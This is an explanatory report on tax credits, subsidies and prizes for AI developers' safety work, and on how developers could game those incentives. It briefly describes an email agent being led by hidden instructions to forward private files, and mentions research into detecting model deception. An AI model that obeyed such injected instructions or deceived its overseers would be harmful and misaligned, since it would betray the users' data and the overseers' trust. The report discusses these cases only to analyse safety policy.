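# Broad and Targeted Incentives for AI Developers' Safety Investment, and How They Can Be Gamed

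## Why a government would pay AI developers for safety work

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train large general-purpose models. Their safety work includes testing models for dangerous abilities before release, building safeguards against misuse, and studying how people can keep control of systems that act on their own. A government that wants more of this work can require it, make developers pay for the harm their systems do, or reward developers for their safety work. Rewards include tax credits, grants, prizes, preference in government purchasing, and payments tied to a safety certificate.

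A broad incentive rewards any developer for a wide range of safety-related spending. A targeted incentive covers only listed activities, measured results or selected firms. Developers can game either kind by meeting its terms without delivering the safety the government wanted to buy.

The argument for paying AI developers to do safety work is that their private incentive to do it is too weak, even though they have plenty of money and lose customers when their products fail. This argument rests on two market failures.

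### Harm to others, and free copying by rivals

A developer bears only part of the harm that an unsafe system causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes this as a typical market failure. A company has less reason to spend money preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The report's example is a system used to make intimate images of a person without their consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that does not appear in the developer's accounts.

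Suppose a safety test costs $10 million and prevents, on average, $50 million of harm, of which $45 million would fall on people outside the company. A developer that considers only its own finances would skip the test, because it would spend $10 million to save itself $5 million. Society as a whole, however, would be $40 million better off with the test. If the government paid the developer slightly more than $5 million to run the test, the developer would come out ahead by running it.

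Developers would have a reason to invest in safety if courts reliably made them compensate everyone they harmed. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain whether existing liability law can do this for AI, because victims struggle to connect a harm to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Competition also discourages safety work, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and that loss can be much larger than the cost of the test.

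The other failure concerns research. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, calls it the "appropriability problem". A firm that publishes a new safety technique has paid for the discovery, but its competitors can use it for free. This is an old problem in the economics of innovation. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, note that copying or building on a known invention is easier than creating it. A developer can respond by doing less safety research or by keeping its results secret. Secrecy protects the developer's advantage but leaves other firms' systems no safer.

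Even if liability worked perfectly and a developer had to pay for all the harm from its own models, it would gain nothing when its published safety method prevented harm from a rival's models. Mandates are also limited, because a government can order companies to adopt a known practice but can hardly order them to discover a new one. The case for a reward is therefore stronger for research that others can use than for a developer's routine testing of its own product.

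Neither failure is complete. Arbel opens with Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt in 1959 and built a lasting reputation for safety. Three years earlier, Ford had offered seat belts for a $9 surcharge and gained no competitive edge. Two carmakers prove little, but Volvo's case shows that a firm can sometimes profit from safety it gives away. Bryan and Teodoridis raise a harder problem, which is that ordinary competition may make AI more controllable anyway, for instance because companies want better code-writing assistants. Public money for that sort of control would buy what the market was about to supply. A government wants additional safety spending, meaning spending that would not have happened without the reward.

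Bryan and Teodoridis also suggest that safety research may be easier to encourage in universities than in private firms. But *AI Security Tax Incentives*, written by Haykel for the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for giving developers a tax credit because the leading ones have the money, the expertise and the closest contact with the newest systems. Bengio and colleagues lend this some support, noting that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that companies hold internal systems more capable than anything outside researchers can study.

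### What developers spend on safety

Hardly anyone outside the companies knows how large the shortfall is. Haykel says that developers put substantially more money into capability than into security and responsibility research, but gives no figure. There appears to be no independent public estimate of total safety spending. Bengio and colleagues report that policymakers have limited information even on how developers test, evaluate and monitor for emerging risks, and the cost of that work is even harder to establish.

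In the absence of accounts, people cite a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute means computing power, mainly the specialised chips on which developers train and run models.

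The wording leaves much unspecified. "Secured to date" limits the pledge to a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of the company's total compute whenever it acquired more. OpenAI gave no schedule for using the compute over the four years. It pledged the compute to the problem, which it expected many teams to work on, and did not say how much the new team would get.

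OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported in *Fortune* that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said the team had never received close to 20%. The company's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One of them said that nobody had set a clear metric, so the promise might have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or perhaps "1% or 2%" for three years with most of it in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

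Some sources now give a more exact figure, saying that the team got 1 to 2% of OpenAI's compute. Arbel repeats this without naming a source. Tech Brew attributes it to *The New Yorker*, and the earliest source seems to be an April 2026 article there by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* reproduces the passage, in which four people who worked on or closely with the team put its actual resources at between 1 and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. The "1% or 2%" in Kahn's article is not earlier confirmation, because it was one person's example of a schedule that the pledge might have allowed.

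The two percentages also have different bases. The pledge refers to compute secured by July 2023, whereas the later figure refers to the company's compute, apparently at the time when the team was working. If OpenAI's compute had hypothetically tripled in between, 2% of the new total would equal 6% of the old one. Using that much in one year would have been on schedule if the pledge meant 5% a year. But the people who spoke to Kahn agreed that the team fell far short, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, reportedly told Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, that the commitment had never been realistic. The shortfall is therefore credible, but the estimate of its size comes from the memory of four unnamed people.

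Even an exact figure for this team would not measure OpenAI's total spending on safety, because the company described the team as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT, and compute leaves out salaries. The episode shows that before a government paid developers for each dollar or chip-hour spent on safety, it would need to decide which work counts, what total to compare it with, and what period to cover.

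### Credit, deduction, subsidy and prize

A tax deduction lowers a company's taxable profit, while a tax credit lowers its tax bill directly. At a tax rate of 21%, an extra $10 million deduction saves a company $2.1 million, and a $10 million credit saves it $10 million.

Proposals sometimes fail to distinguish tax credits from deductions. Haykel imagines a developer named Matrix with $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying spending, meaning spending that counts toward the reward. A 25% credit on that spending would be worth $10 million. But Haykel describes the $10 million as a "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income. An exemption works like a deduction, so at a 21% tax rate it would save Matrix $2.1 million, about a fifth as much as the credit. A company that makes a loss gets no immediate benefit from either unless the credit is refundable, meaning the government pays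 it out in cash, which Haykel mentions as an option for such developers.

A subsidy is any public payment or concession that makes an activity cheaper. Tax credits and deductions are subsidies, and so are grants, which the government pays directly. A prize pays only after someone delivers a specified result. According to the *New Yorker* article, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked of endowing a prize before he turned to the idea of an in-house Superalignment team.

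The choice between these instruments also determines who bears the risk of failure. With a grant or a credit for research costs (push funding), the government pays even if the research fails. With a prize (pull funding), the developer covers the cost until it succeeds, which is easier for a company with cash in hand.

### Targeting by activity, by result and by firm

A government can narrow a reward by listing the activities that qualify, setting a required result, or choosing which firms may claim it. A scheme can be strict on one of these and loose on another.

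The Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which Arbel takes as a model, is narrow by activity because its tax credit rewards only work on treatments for rare diseases. It is broad by firm, since any drug company may do such work. A company can claim the credit whether or not the drug succeeds.

Haykel's proposal, by contrast, covers a wide range of research but limits which companies may claim. Its eight eligible research areas include fairness, data privacy and collaboration between humans and AI, as well as alignment and security. Only developers of frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, may claim. They must also maintain a public preparedness framework, which sets out how the company will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Haykel counted three major US developers with a working framework: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Bengio and colleagues counted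 12 companies that published or updated documents of this kind in 2025, so the same rule would now admit more firms than when Haykel wrote it.

Arbel proposes targeting by result through an "AI Safety Usage Credit". Businesses and individuals would get a tax reduction, perhaps 10%, on what they pay for AI services that hold a safety certificate. The credit is narrow because only certified systems qualify, but it is open to suppliers from any country and lets them choose how to make their systems safe. Arbel concedes that a comprehensive set of criteria may not exist yet, and would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year.

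Arbel also suggests an "AI Safety Charter", which would target incentives by firm. Companies that demonstrate leadership in safety would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance procedures and access to government datasets. The benefits would go to a few chosen companies but would not depend on any particular line of research. Someone would still have to judge companies' activities or results to decide which ones lead.

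A government that limits an incentive to certain activities, results or firms needs to know enough to choose them well. To list activities, it must judge which research will turn out to matter. Bryan and Teodoridis recall that researchers in the 1950s were working on dozens of nuclear reactor types, but by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light water reactors came to dominate the world's nuclear industry, although experts even then did not consider them the most promising design for efficiency or safety. That example mostly concerns licensing, whereas a tax credit would leave unlisted research legal but make it relatively more expensive. To target results, the government needs a trustworthy measure, because a poor one encourages safetywashing, the presentation of general capability progress, or of publicity, as progress in safety.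 To target firms, it needs officials who can distinguish careful companies from well-connected ones.

### Where policy stands in December 2026

No government appears to have enacted a tax credit specifically for AI safety. This is more certain for the US Congress than for US states or other countries, where a provision in the tax code could escape notice. Congress is mainly debating obligations. Among the federal proposals described in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), tax benefits come up in connection with data centres. A bill by Senator Mark Warner would make those benefits conditional on efficiency and sustainability standards.

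The bills on model safety take a different approach. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the summer of 2026 with bipartisan support, would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Other bills would ban superintelligence, require companies to keep a way to shut down their systems, or make developers liable for hacking by AI agents. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had passed committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

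The political argument for rewards has lost some of its force. Arbel wrote in April 2026 that there was little organised appetite in Washington for mandates, and that tax credits could pass where mandates could not. In November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, read the result as an electoral mandate to address AI, though what form that would take remains unclear. Some developers have also moved towards mandates. OpenAI has backed a measure that would require independent audits, CBS News reported, and Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Mandates, like rewards, raise the question of which firms to target. Anthropic's bill follows a framework from the company whose duties would apply only to developers with very large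 models and either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

None of this is federal law yet. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), there was still no clear consensus in early December on which ideas would reach a final bill, and President Trump, who prefers "self-policing", remains hostile to anything that might slow the industry. The accord he signed with the heads of six technology companies in September is voluntary. Several states have gone further. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists a California law, in force since January 2026, that makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents; a New York law that takes effect in January 2027; and annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028.

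Mandates of this kind would change which safety work is worth rewarding. Once the law requires a developer to commission an audit, a credit for the audit's cost pays for something the developer would have spent money on anyway.

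## How a tax credit changes what a developer spends on safety

US tax law already subsidises AI developers' research, and the subsidy is the same whether the research makes models safer or more capable. A safety credit would add to the existing rules, so its effect depends partly on what they already subsidise.

### The tax breaks that developers already have

One existing rule is a deduction for research costs. From 1954, US companies could deduct these costs in the year they paid them, according to Mondaq's *To Expense Or Amortize R&D, That Is The Question*. From 2022, they had to spread the deduction over five years for domestic research and 15 years for foreign research. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in a new section 174A of the tax code, but kept the 15-year rule for foreign research.

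In 2021, before the deduction shrank, US corporations deducted more than $327 billion of research costs and saved $69 billion in tax, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University. They saved 21 cents per dollar deducted because the corporate tax rate is 21%. A dollar of domestic research therefore costs a profitable developer 79 cents after tax, whether the developer spends it on testing a model for dangerous abilities or on making the model faster.

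Where a developer does the work matters more than the work's purpose. Suppose a developer has a discount rate of 10%, so it values $1.10 next year the same as $1 today. If it employs a safety team in London and has to spread the deduction over 15 years, the tax saving on each dollar it spends is worth only about 11 cents today.

The other rule is the research credit in section 41 of the tax code. Congress introduced it in 1981 and made it permanent in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Tax Credit* (2022). The main part of the credit equals 20% of a company's qualified research expenses above a "base amount", according to the official text on govinfo. Compute Law Blog reports that most technology companies use a simpler version, which pays 14% of qualified spending above half the company's average over the previous three years. Qualified expenses include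 the wages of people who do experimental research to resolve a technical uncertainty. Both training a larger model and studying how to control one can meet that description.

Computing power is a large part of what developers spend, but it is harder to claim under section 41 than wages. A developer that rents computers for research can count the rent only if it is not the "primary user" of the machines. The rule is meant to stop companies from moving their own equipment off-site and renting it back. In June 2026 OpenAI asked the US Treasury to change the rule, because AI developers often reserve whole blocks of a cloud provider's chips for themselves. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026), an opinion column by the law professor Andrew Leahey, supports the request, arguing that exclusive use of a provider's chips is not the same as owning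 them.

Meta, which owns many of its data centres, took another route, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in Mint's *Meta’s AI Data Center tax strategy that saves billions*. It classified large AI data centres as experimental "pilot models" and claimed the research credit for them. The credit cut Meta's tax bill by about $700 million in 2023, before it adopted this approach, and by $3.9 billion in 2025. Tax experts quoted in the investigation doubt that ordinary commercial chips count as a research expense. Meta says it is using incentives Congress created to encourage this kind of investment. TechRadar's *Meta shaved $6 billion off its tax bill with 'experimental' data centers* reports that Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation put the credit's total cost in 2025 at $32.1 billion, so Meta accounts for roughly a tenth of it.

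A subsidy that treats all research alike goes mostly to whatever companies already do most. In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 article in the *SMU Law Review*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI developers invest tens to hundreds of times as much in capability as in safety. If that is roughly right, a neutral tax break is split between the two in about the same proportion. It makes safety research cheaper, but it gives a developer no reason to move researchers from capability work to safety work.

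### Two proposals for a safety credit

In March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group for which Haykel wrote, published *AI Security Tax Incentive*, which proposes a 25% credit for research on AI security and responsible development. The credit is meant to complement the existing research incentives. To qualify, a developer would have to maintain the public safety framework described earlier, spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before, and publish its findings, with redactions where security required them. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the scheme and could consult other agencies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, on definitions. The credit would expire after ten years so that Congress could review whether it worked.

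The publication condition addresses the problem of rivals copying safety work for free. The government pays part of the cost, and in return other developers can use the result. But a developer can choose which projects to claim for. If keeping a technique secret gives it a competitive advantage worth $5 million, it will not publish for a $1 million credit. The condition therefore favours work that the developer would have published anyway.

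Axios reported that ARI lobbied Republicans to include the credit in the 2025 budget reconciliation package because it thought they would accept a financial incentive more readily than new regulation. The package became law and restored the immediate deduction for domestic research, which gave developers a tax break for research of every kind but apparently no extra one for safety.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a separate tax credit for AI safety research. Their larger scheme also includes incentives for customers who buy safe products, and it would let the government take back tax benefits from developers whose systems prove unsafe, which is known as recapture. They argue that a tax incentive can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. An abstract of their 2025 draft on TaxProf Blog describes the idea as a reworking of existing research credits. Narotzki,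 a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, says the proposal would start with broad categories of safety spending that officials can verify, such as alignment research and tests of resistance to attack, and refine them as the field matures.

In his shorter account of the proposal, Arbel says the credit would address a problem of allocation rather than financing. Drug companies had plenty of money before 1983, and the orphan drug credit changed which diseases they spent it on. He hopes a safety credit would have a similar effect on how research directors assign engineers and chips. In support, he points to the hundreds of orphan drugs approved in the decades after the Act, but that number does not show how many of them companies would have developed without the credit.

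### The price of a dollar of safety research

Arbel describes the purpose of his credit but gives no rate, so ARI's proposal is easier to work through with numbers. Haykel's fictional developer, Matrix, has $40 million of qualifying spending. A true 25% credit would save it $10 million, while the exemption Haykel describes would save it $2.1 million, or just over 5% of that spending.

The difference matters because the developer compares the cost of safety research with the cost of other research. Leaving section 41 aside, both cost Matrix 79 cents per dollar after the ordinary deduction. An exemption would lower the cost of safety research to about 74 cents. A credit would lower it to 54 cents if Matrix could still deduct its full spending, or to about 59 cents if Congress disallowed the deduction for the part covered by the credit. An online forum post, *Tax incentives for AI safety*, proposes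 letting developers deduct an extra 50% of their safety costs. At a 21% tax rate, that extra deduction is worth 10.5 cents per dollar, less than half as much as a 25% credit, even though the percentage is twice as high.

ARI leaves the definitions to the Treasury and the IRS, and how they treat computing power could matter as much as the credit's rate. For a project with $3 million of salaries and $7 million of rented computing power, a 25% credit would pay $2.5 million if both counted. It would pay only $750,000 if the Treasury borrowed the section 41 rules and the developer were the primary user of the machines, because the rental would not count.

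Even a generous credit may not get safety teams more chips. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $2 to rent, and the developer could earn $4 by using it to serve customers. When chips are scarce, using that hour for safety research means giving up the $4. A 25% credit on the rental cost returns 50 cents, which is too little to change the decision. The former Superalignment researchers described a similar situation at OpenAI, where they believed the better hardware went to profitable work. A credit is more likely to change decisions about things a developer can simply buy more of, such as outside testing.

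Whoever decides how much to spend on safety also has to notice the credit. A tax department claims it months after the research team has spent the money, and it lowers the whole company's tax bill. Unless managers adjust the safety budget to reflect this, the research director Arbel has in mind faces the same choice as before, and the company can spend the saving on anything, including larger training runs.

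### Beating last year's spending

Schemes often require a developer to exceed a baseline of past spending before it gets the reward, to avoid paying for work it would have done anyway. ARI's baseline is the previous year's spending, and Haykel says that this ensures the credit encourages new investment rather than subsidising existing investment. Whether the baseline does this depends on what the developer receives after passing it.

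Suppose Matrix spent $36 million last year and spends $40 million this year. If the 25% credit applies to all its spending once Matrix passes the baseline, Matrix receives $10 million. If the credit applies only to the $4 million increase, Matrix receives $1 million. ARI's memo does not specify which it intends, but Haykel applies the rate to the full $40 million. On that reading, $9 million of the credit rewards Matrix for matching last year's spending.

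This version has a cliff. If Matrix spends exactly $36 million, it gets nothing, but one more dollar earns it $9 million. A company that had planned to cut its safety budget to $30 million would therefore profit from spending another $6 million to collect the $9 million, even if the extra work had no value to it, and the credit would prevent a real cut. But a company that wanted to keep its budget at $40 million could raise its spending by one dollar each year and receive $10 million every time. Over the ten years before ARI's credit expired, it would collect about $100 million for raising its annual safety budget by ten dollars. Usually it wouldn't even need to add the dollar deliberately, because ordinary wage inflation would raise the cost of the same team above the previous year's figure.

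Paying only for the increase solves this problem but weakens the incentive. An extra dollar of safety spending this year earns Matrix 25 cents. It also raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which lowers next year's credit by 25 cents. Matrix gains only by receiving the money a year earlier. If *i* is its discount rate, the extra dollar is worth

0.25 − 0.25/(1 + *i*) = 0.25 × *i*/(1 + *i*).

At a discount rate of 10%, that comes to 2.3 cents. At 20%, it is 4.2 cents, still far below the advertised 25. If Matrix permanently raises its safety budget by $1 million a year, for example, it receives a $250,000 credit only in the first year, because after that the higher budget is its baseline.

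The formula applies only if Matrix also exceeds its baseline next year. If it expects to spend less next year, it will get no credit then anyway, so raising the baseline costs it nothing and an extra dollar this year earns the full 25 cents. Matrix therefore has a reason to alternate between high and low years. If it spends $40 million every year, it never receives a credit, but if it alternates between $60 million and $20 million, it receives $10 million every second year for the same average spending.

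In the low years the credit discourages safety work, because a dollar of safety spending earns nothing and reduces the following year's credit by 25 cents. Some of the alternation might exist only on paper, for instance if a developer paid for two years of cloud computing in one. But if it hired and dismissed researchers to follow the pattern, or put off testing a new model until a high year, the credit would make its safety work worse. The expiry date adds a similar distortion, because spending in the tenth year doesn't reduce any later credit. Developers would therefore have a reason to delay projects until then.

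A longer averaging period, like the one in the simpler version of the section 41 credit, weakens these effects. The table compares four designs, all with a 25% rate, for a developer that spent $28 million, $32 million and $36 million in the last three years and spends $40 million now. The right-hand column shows how much one more dollar of spending adds to the developer's credits, in present value at a 10% discount rate, assuming that the developer stays above its baseline in later years.

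| What the 25% credit applies to | Credit this year | Value of one more dollar |
|---|---|---|
| All spending, once it passes last year's | $10 million | 25 cents |
| The increase over last year's spending | $1 million | 2.3 cents |
| Spending above half the average of the last three years | $6 million | 14.6 cents |
| Spending above a fixed baseline of $36 million | $1 million | 25 cents |

The fixed baseline looks best, since it gives the full incentive at a tenth of the cost of the first design. But it goes out of date quickly in an industry that grows this fast. If Matrix's safety budget would have grown to $100 million within five years without any credit, a baseline of $36 million would by then let it claim the credit on $64 million that it would have spent anyway. A new developer has no past spending, so every dollar would qualify under a rule based on its own history.

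A government could instead set the baseline as a share of each developer's total research spending. If the share were 5%, a developer with $1 billion of research spending would earn the credit only on safety spending above $50 million. A developer already spending more than 5% on safety would still collect more as its research budget grew, but for any given budget it could raise its credit only by giving safety a larger share. This comes closer to Arbel's aim of changing how developers divide their research spending. It would also require the government to audit the whole research budget, because a developer could lower its baseline and earn a larger credit by classifying some of its capability research as a non-research expense.

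### Developers that owe no tax

The examples so far assume that the developer owes enough tax to use the credit. A developer that makes a loss does not, so it has to wait unless the credit is refundable. Under section 41, a company can carry an unused credit forward for up to 20 years, according to Compute Law Blog. At a 10% discount rate, a $10 million credit is worth $6.2 million today if the developer uses it in five years, and $3.9 million if it uses it in ten. If the developer fails before it makes a profit, the credit is worth nothing. Small start-ups can set some of their research credit against payroll taxes instead, but a company that trains leading models is unlikely to count as small.

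The 2025 tax law probably increased the number of developers in this position. Take a company with $1 billion of revenue, $1 billion of domestic research costs and, for simplicity, no other expenses. Between 2022 and the change in the law, it could deduct only 10% of a year's research costs in that year. In its first year it therefore had $900 million of taxable income and owed $189 million in tax, more than enough to use a $10 million safety credit. Now it can deduct all its research costs immediately and owes nothing, so the more generous general deduction has made the targeted credit less useful to it.

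It is only partly clear which developers could use a non-refundable credit today. Meta could, at least in principle, because it still pays some federal income tax. ITEP's *Meta’s Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers* reports that the company paid a low rate, 3.5% of its 2025 profits. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is also highly profitable.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic have taxable profit, because corporate tax returns are confidential and fast-growing revenue is weak evidence of it. OpenAI has committed to buying $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle, according to a letter Senator Elizabeth Warren sent the company. Costs that large could use up much of its revenue before it had any taxable income. Haykel's example avoids this problem because Matrix, with its $1 billion of income, resembles a division of Google more than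 an independent developer.

A credit open to every frontier developer can therefore benefit only those with profits from advertising or other businesses. ARI's memo does not address this, but Haykel suggests that the credit could be refundable, transferable or tradeable for developers that make a loss. A developer could sell a transferable credit to a company that owes tax. If the buyer paid 90 cents on the dollar, Matrix would get $9 million for its $10 million credit and the buyer would gain $1 million.

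A refund is also worth less the later it is paid. Israel introduced a refundable credit for research in general in 2026, and EY (2026) reports that the government pays out unused amounts as a cash grant after four years. At a 10% discount rate, $10 million paid in four years is worth $6.8 million to a developer today. That is little better than carrying the credit forward for five years, although the developer would not have to make a profit to receive the money.

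### How much more developers would spend

A tax credit's effect on safety spending depends on the elasticity of that spending, which is the percentage by which it rises when the price of safety work falls by 1%. Nobody has observed this elasticity for AI developers, because no safety credit seems to exist yet. We can still calculate how much the credit's effect would vary with it.

Suppose Matrix would spend $40 million on safety without a credit, and a 25% credit on all its safety spending lowers the price by 25%. With an elasticity of 0.5, spending rises by 12.5%, or $5 million. The government then pays 25% of $45 million, or $11.25 million, which works out to $2.25 for each additional dollar of safety spending. With an elasticity of 1, Matrix adds $10 million and the government pays $1.25 for each additional dollar. With an elasticity of 2, Matrix adds $20 million and the government pays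 75 cents for each additional dollar.

A credit that applied only to spending above a fixed $40 million baseline would cost the government 25 cents per additional dollar in all three cases, provided the baseline still matched what Matrix would have spent without the credit. A credit on the increase over the previous year would cost little, but it would lower the effective price by only 2.3%, so Matrix would spend less than $2 million more even with an elasticity of 2.

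Paying $2.25 for a dollar of additional spending can be worthwhile. Most of the money goes to the developer's shareholders for work the developer would have done anyway, and taxpayers have to make up the lost revenue. But if the additional $5 million of work prevented $25 million of harm to the public, society would gain. If the developer spent that $5 million on reports that nobody used, the government would have paid $11.25 million for almost nothing.

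Results for research credits in general cover many industries and kinds of work, so they would be a weak guide to how strongly safety spending would respond to a credit. Arbel's argument suggests a strong response, because the starting level is so low that a modest sum could increase it by a large percentage. The shortage of chips and the limited supply of researchers suggest a smaller effect. If only a few hundred people can do a certain kind of safety research, and every developer uses its credit to compete for them, much of the money will go into higher salaries for the same work. Safety spending would rise, but the amount of research would barely change. Over several years the higher pay might draw more people into the field, so a credit that developers expected to last would probably achieve more than one they thought Congress might soon repeal.

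Tax records would not show whether a credit increased safety spending either. Meta's research credit grew more than fivefold between 2023 and 2025, and the reported change in how it classified its data centres accounts for at least part of that growth. A safety credit would give developers a similar reason to relabel existing or unrelated spending as qualifying spending. An evaluation that counted only the dollars claimed would treat this as a success. To measure additional spending, the government would need to know what each developer spent before and after the credit began, under the same definition of safety work.

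## Deciding which work counts as safety

A safety credit pays for whatever the tax rules define as safety work. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lists eight research areas that would qualify for its 25% credit, an approach Haykel calls "expansive". Much of the work developers already do to make their products sell would fit at least one of these areas.

### The eight areas in ARI's proposal

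| Area | What it covers | Product work that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| AI security | Protection against attacks and unauthorised access | Guarding a model's files against theft |
| AI alignment | Ways to make systems align with human values | Training a chatbot to give answers users prefer |
| Transparency | Interpretability and explainability | Showing customers the reasons for an answer |
| AI governance | Oversight frameworks and risk management | Controls that let an employer manage its staff's use of AI |
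| Data privacy | Methods that preserve privacy | Keeping one business customer's data away from another's |
| AI safety | Robustness and fail-safe mechanisms | Making a coding assistant recover from a crash |
| Fairness | Comparable benefits for all users | Improving a chatbot's Hindi or Portuguese |
| Human-AI collaboration | Effective ways for people and AI to interact | Designing and testing a user interface |

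In several of these areas, developers already have a strong reason to spend. A leading model is expensive to train, so its developer will pay to prevent its theft. This also benefits the public, because a thief could remove the model's safeguards. But the developer would buy most of this protection without a credit. Business customers demand privacy and management controls before they sign a contract. Some governance work is compulsory, since California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

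ARI's two documents define fairness differently, and the difference could be expensive. The original memo covers methods for finding and reducing discriminatory outcomes, which would include checking whether a hiring tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men. Haykel's later explanation covers methods for ensuring that all users get "comparable benefits". Under that wording, a developer could claim the incentive for making its chatbot as good in Hindi as in English, which would also help it enter a market of hundreds of millions of people.

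Human-AI collaboration is probably the widest area. It would cover a study of when doctors should distrust an AI system's reading of a scan, and could also cover a test of which screen layout makes office workers use an assistant more often.

The proposal pays only for research and requires the developer to publish its findings, which Haykel says would let outsiders judge whether the credit was promoting meaningful work. Routine interface design would be hard to claim because it rarely produces anything worth publishing. But a developer could attach a small publishable study to a large product project and claim for both, unless the rules restricted the claim to the cost of the study. The Treasury and the tax service could add that restriction and define the eight areas more narrowly, though Congress would have to vote on the credit before those rules settled what it covered.

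### Why the same work serves both purposes

Work that makes a system both safer and more useful would be hard to classify even under a careful definition. In training on human feedback, for example, workers compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the main model until its answers score well with the second. This can make a chatbot refuse to help build a weapon. It also makes the chatbot follow instructions, stay on the subject and write clearly, which customers pay for.

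It's hard to say how much of such a project is safety work. A training run might cost $20 million and use 100,000 comparisons, of which 10,000 concern dangerous requests. The developer could claim the full $20 million, on the grounds that the whole run aligns the model with human preferences. It could also claim $2 million, in proportion to the number of comparisons, or only the $1 million it would have saved by leaving out the dangerous requests. A 25% credit would be worth $5 million, $500,000 or $250,000, respectively. The $1 million figure best measures what safety added to the cost, but it is the hardest to check because it depends on the cost of a run that never took place.

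Robustness means that a system keeps working properly when its input is unusual or hostile. For example, an AI agent that reads email might open a message containing hidden instructions to forward private files. A developer that trains the agent to ignore such instructions prevents harm and also gets a product that a bank might buy. Customers may then trust the agent with more important tasks and supervise it less, so its remaining failures could do more damage.

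Interpretability is the study of the calculations inside a model. Researchers hope to use it to recognise internal signs of deception that tests of a model's answers could miss. The same tools might help a developer build a better or cheaper model by showing why the current one makes mistakes in arithmetic, or which parts of it are unnecessary.

Evaluations also serve both safety and commercial purposes. If a developer tests whether a model can find flaws in software, the result indicates how dangerous the model would be in a criminal's hands. It also shows whether the latest round of training worked, and the sales team can quote it to customers who want to find flaws in their own software.

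Dual-purpose work can improve safety, but whether a government should pay for it depends on how much of it developers would do anyway for commercial reasons. A developer will probably protect its email agent against common attacks, because customers would notice them. It has less reason to protect the agent against a rare attack that would mostly hurt people who are not its customers. A credit could lead to more of the second kind of protection, but both kinds involve the same engineers, the same methods and probably the same budget line.

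### A wide definition or a narrow list

Under a wide definition, the government pays for a lot of work that developers have already planned. Matrix, for example, spends $40 million on research that it does only for safety, and $400 million on product work that a generous reading of the eight areas would include. Leaving baselines aside, suppose again that a 25% credit leads it to add $10 million of pure safety research. If only pure safety research qualifies, the government pays $1.25 for each additional dollar of it. If the product work qualifies too, the government pays $112.5 million, or $11.25 for each additional dollar.

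That calculation assumes the product work stays the same. If Matrix expanded that work too, the credit would speed up its product development. If the definition of safety work is wide enough, the safety credit becomes a second general research credit.

A narrow list is cheaper, but it goes out of date. A list written in 2021 would probably have omitted checking a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, which became a major line of research only after developers began training models to reason at length in text, around 2024. The credit would have favoured older methods until officials added the new one.

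A credit for listed work may also draw researchers away from better work. A developer might be considering two projects that each cost $1 million, a listed one worth $900,000 to it and an unlisted one worth $1.1 million. Without a credit, it would do only the unlisted project. A 25% credit cuts the cost of the listed project to $750,000, so the developer would gain $150,000 from it, compared with $100,000 from the unlisted one. If the developer has only enough researchers for one project, it will choose the less valuable one. Its accounts would show $1 million of new qualifying spending, even if all of that money was moved from unlisted safety work.

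A government could avoid lists by asking whether a project would make money. Congress tried this in the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which at first required companies to show that a drug would be unprofitable. *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization* (Yin, 2006) reports that companies hardly responded, and that critics blamed the cost and difficulty of proving it. In 1984, Congress allowed companies to qualify by showing that a disease affected fewer than 200,000 Americans. For an AI developer, proving that an interpretability project had no commercial value would be at least as difficult as proving that a drug would be unprofitable.

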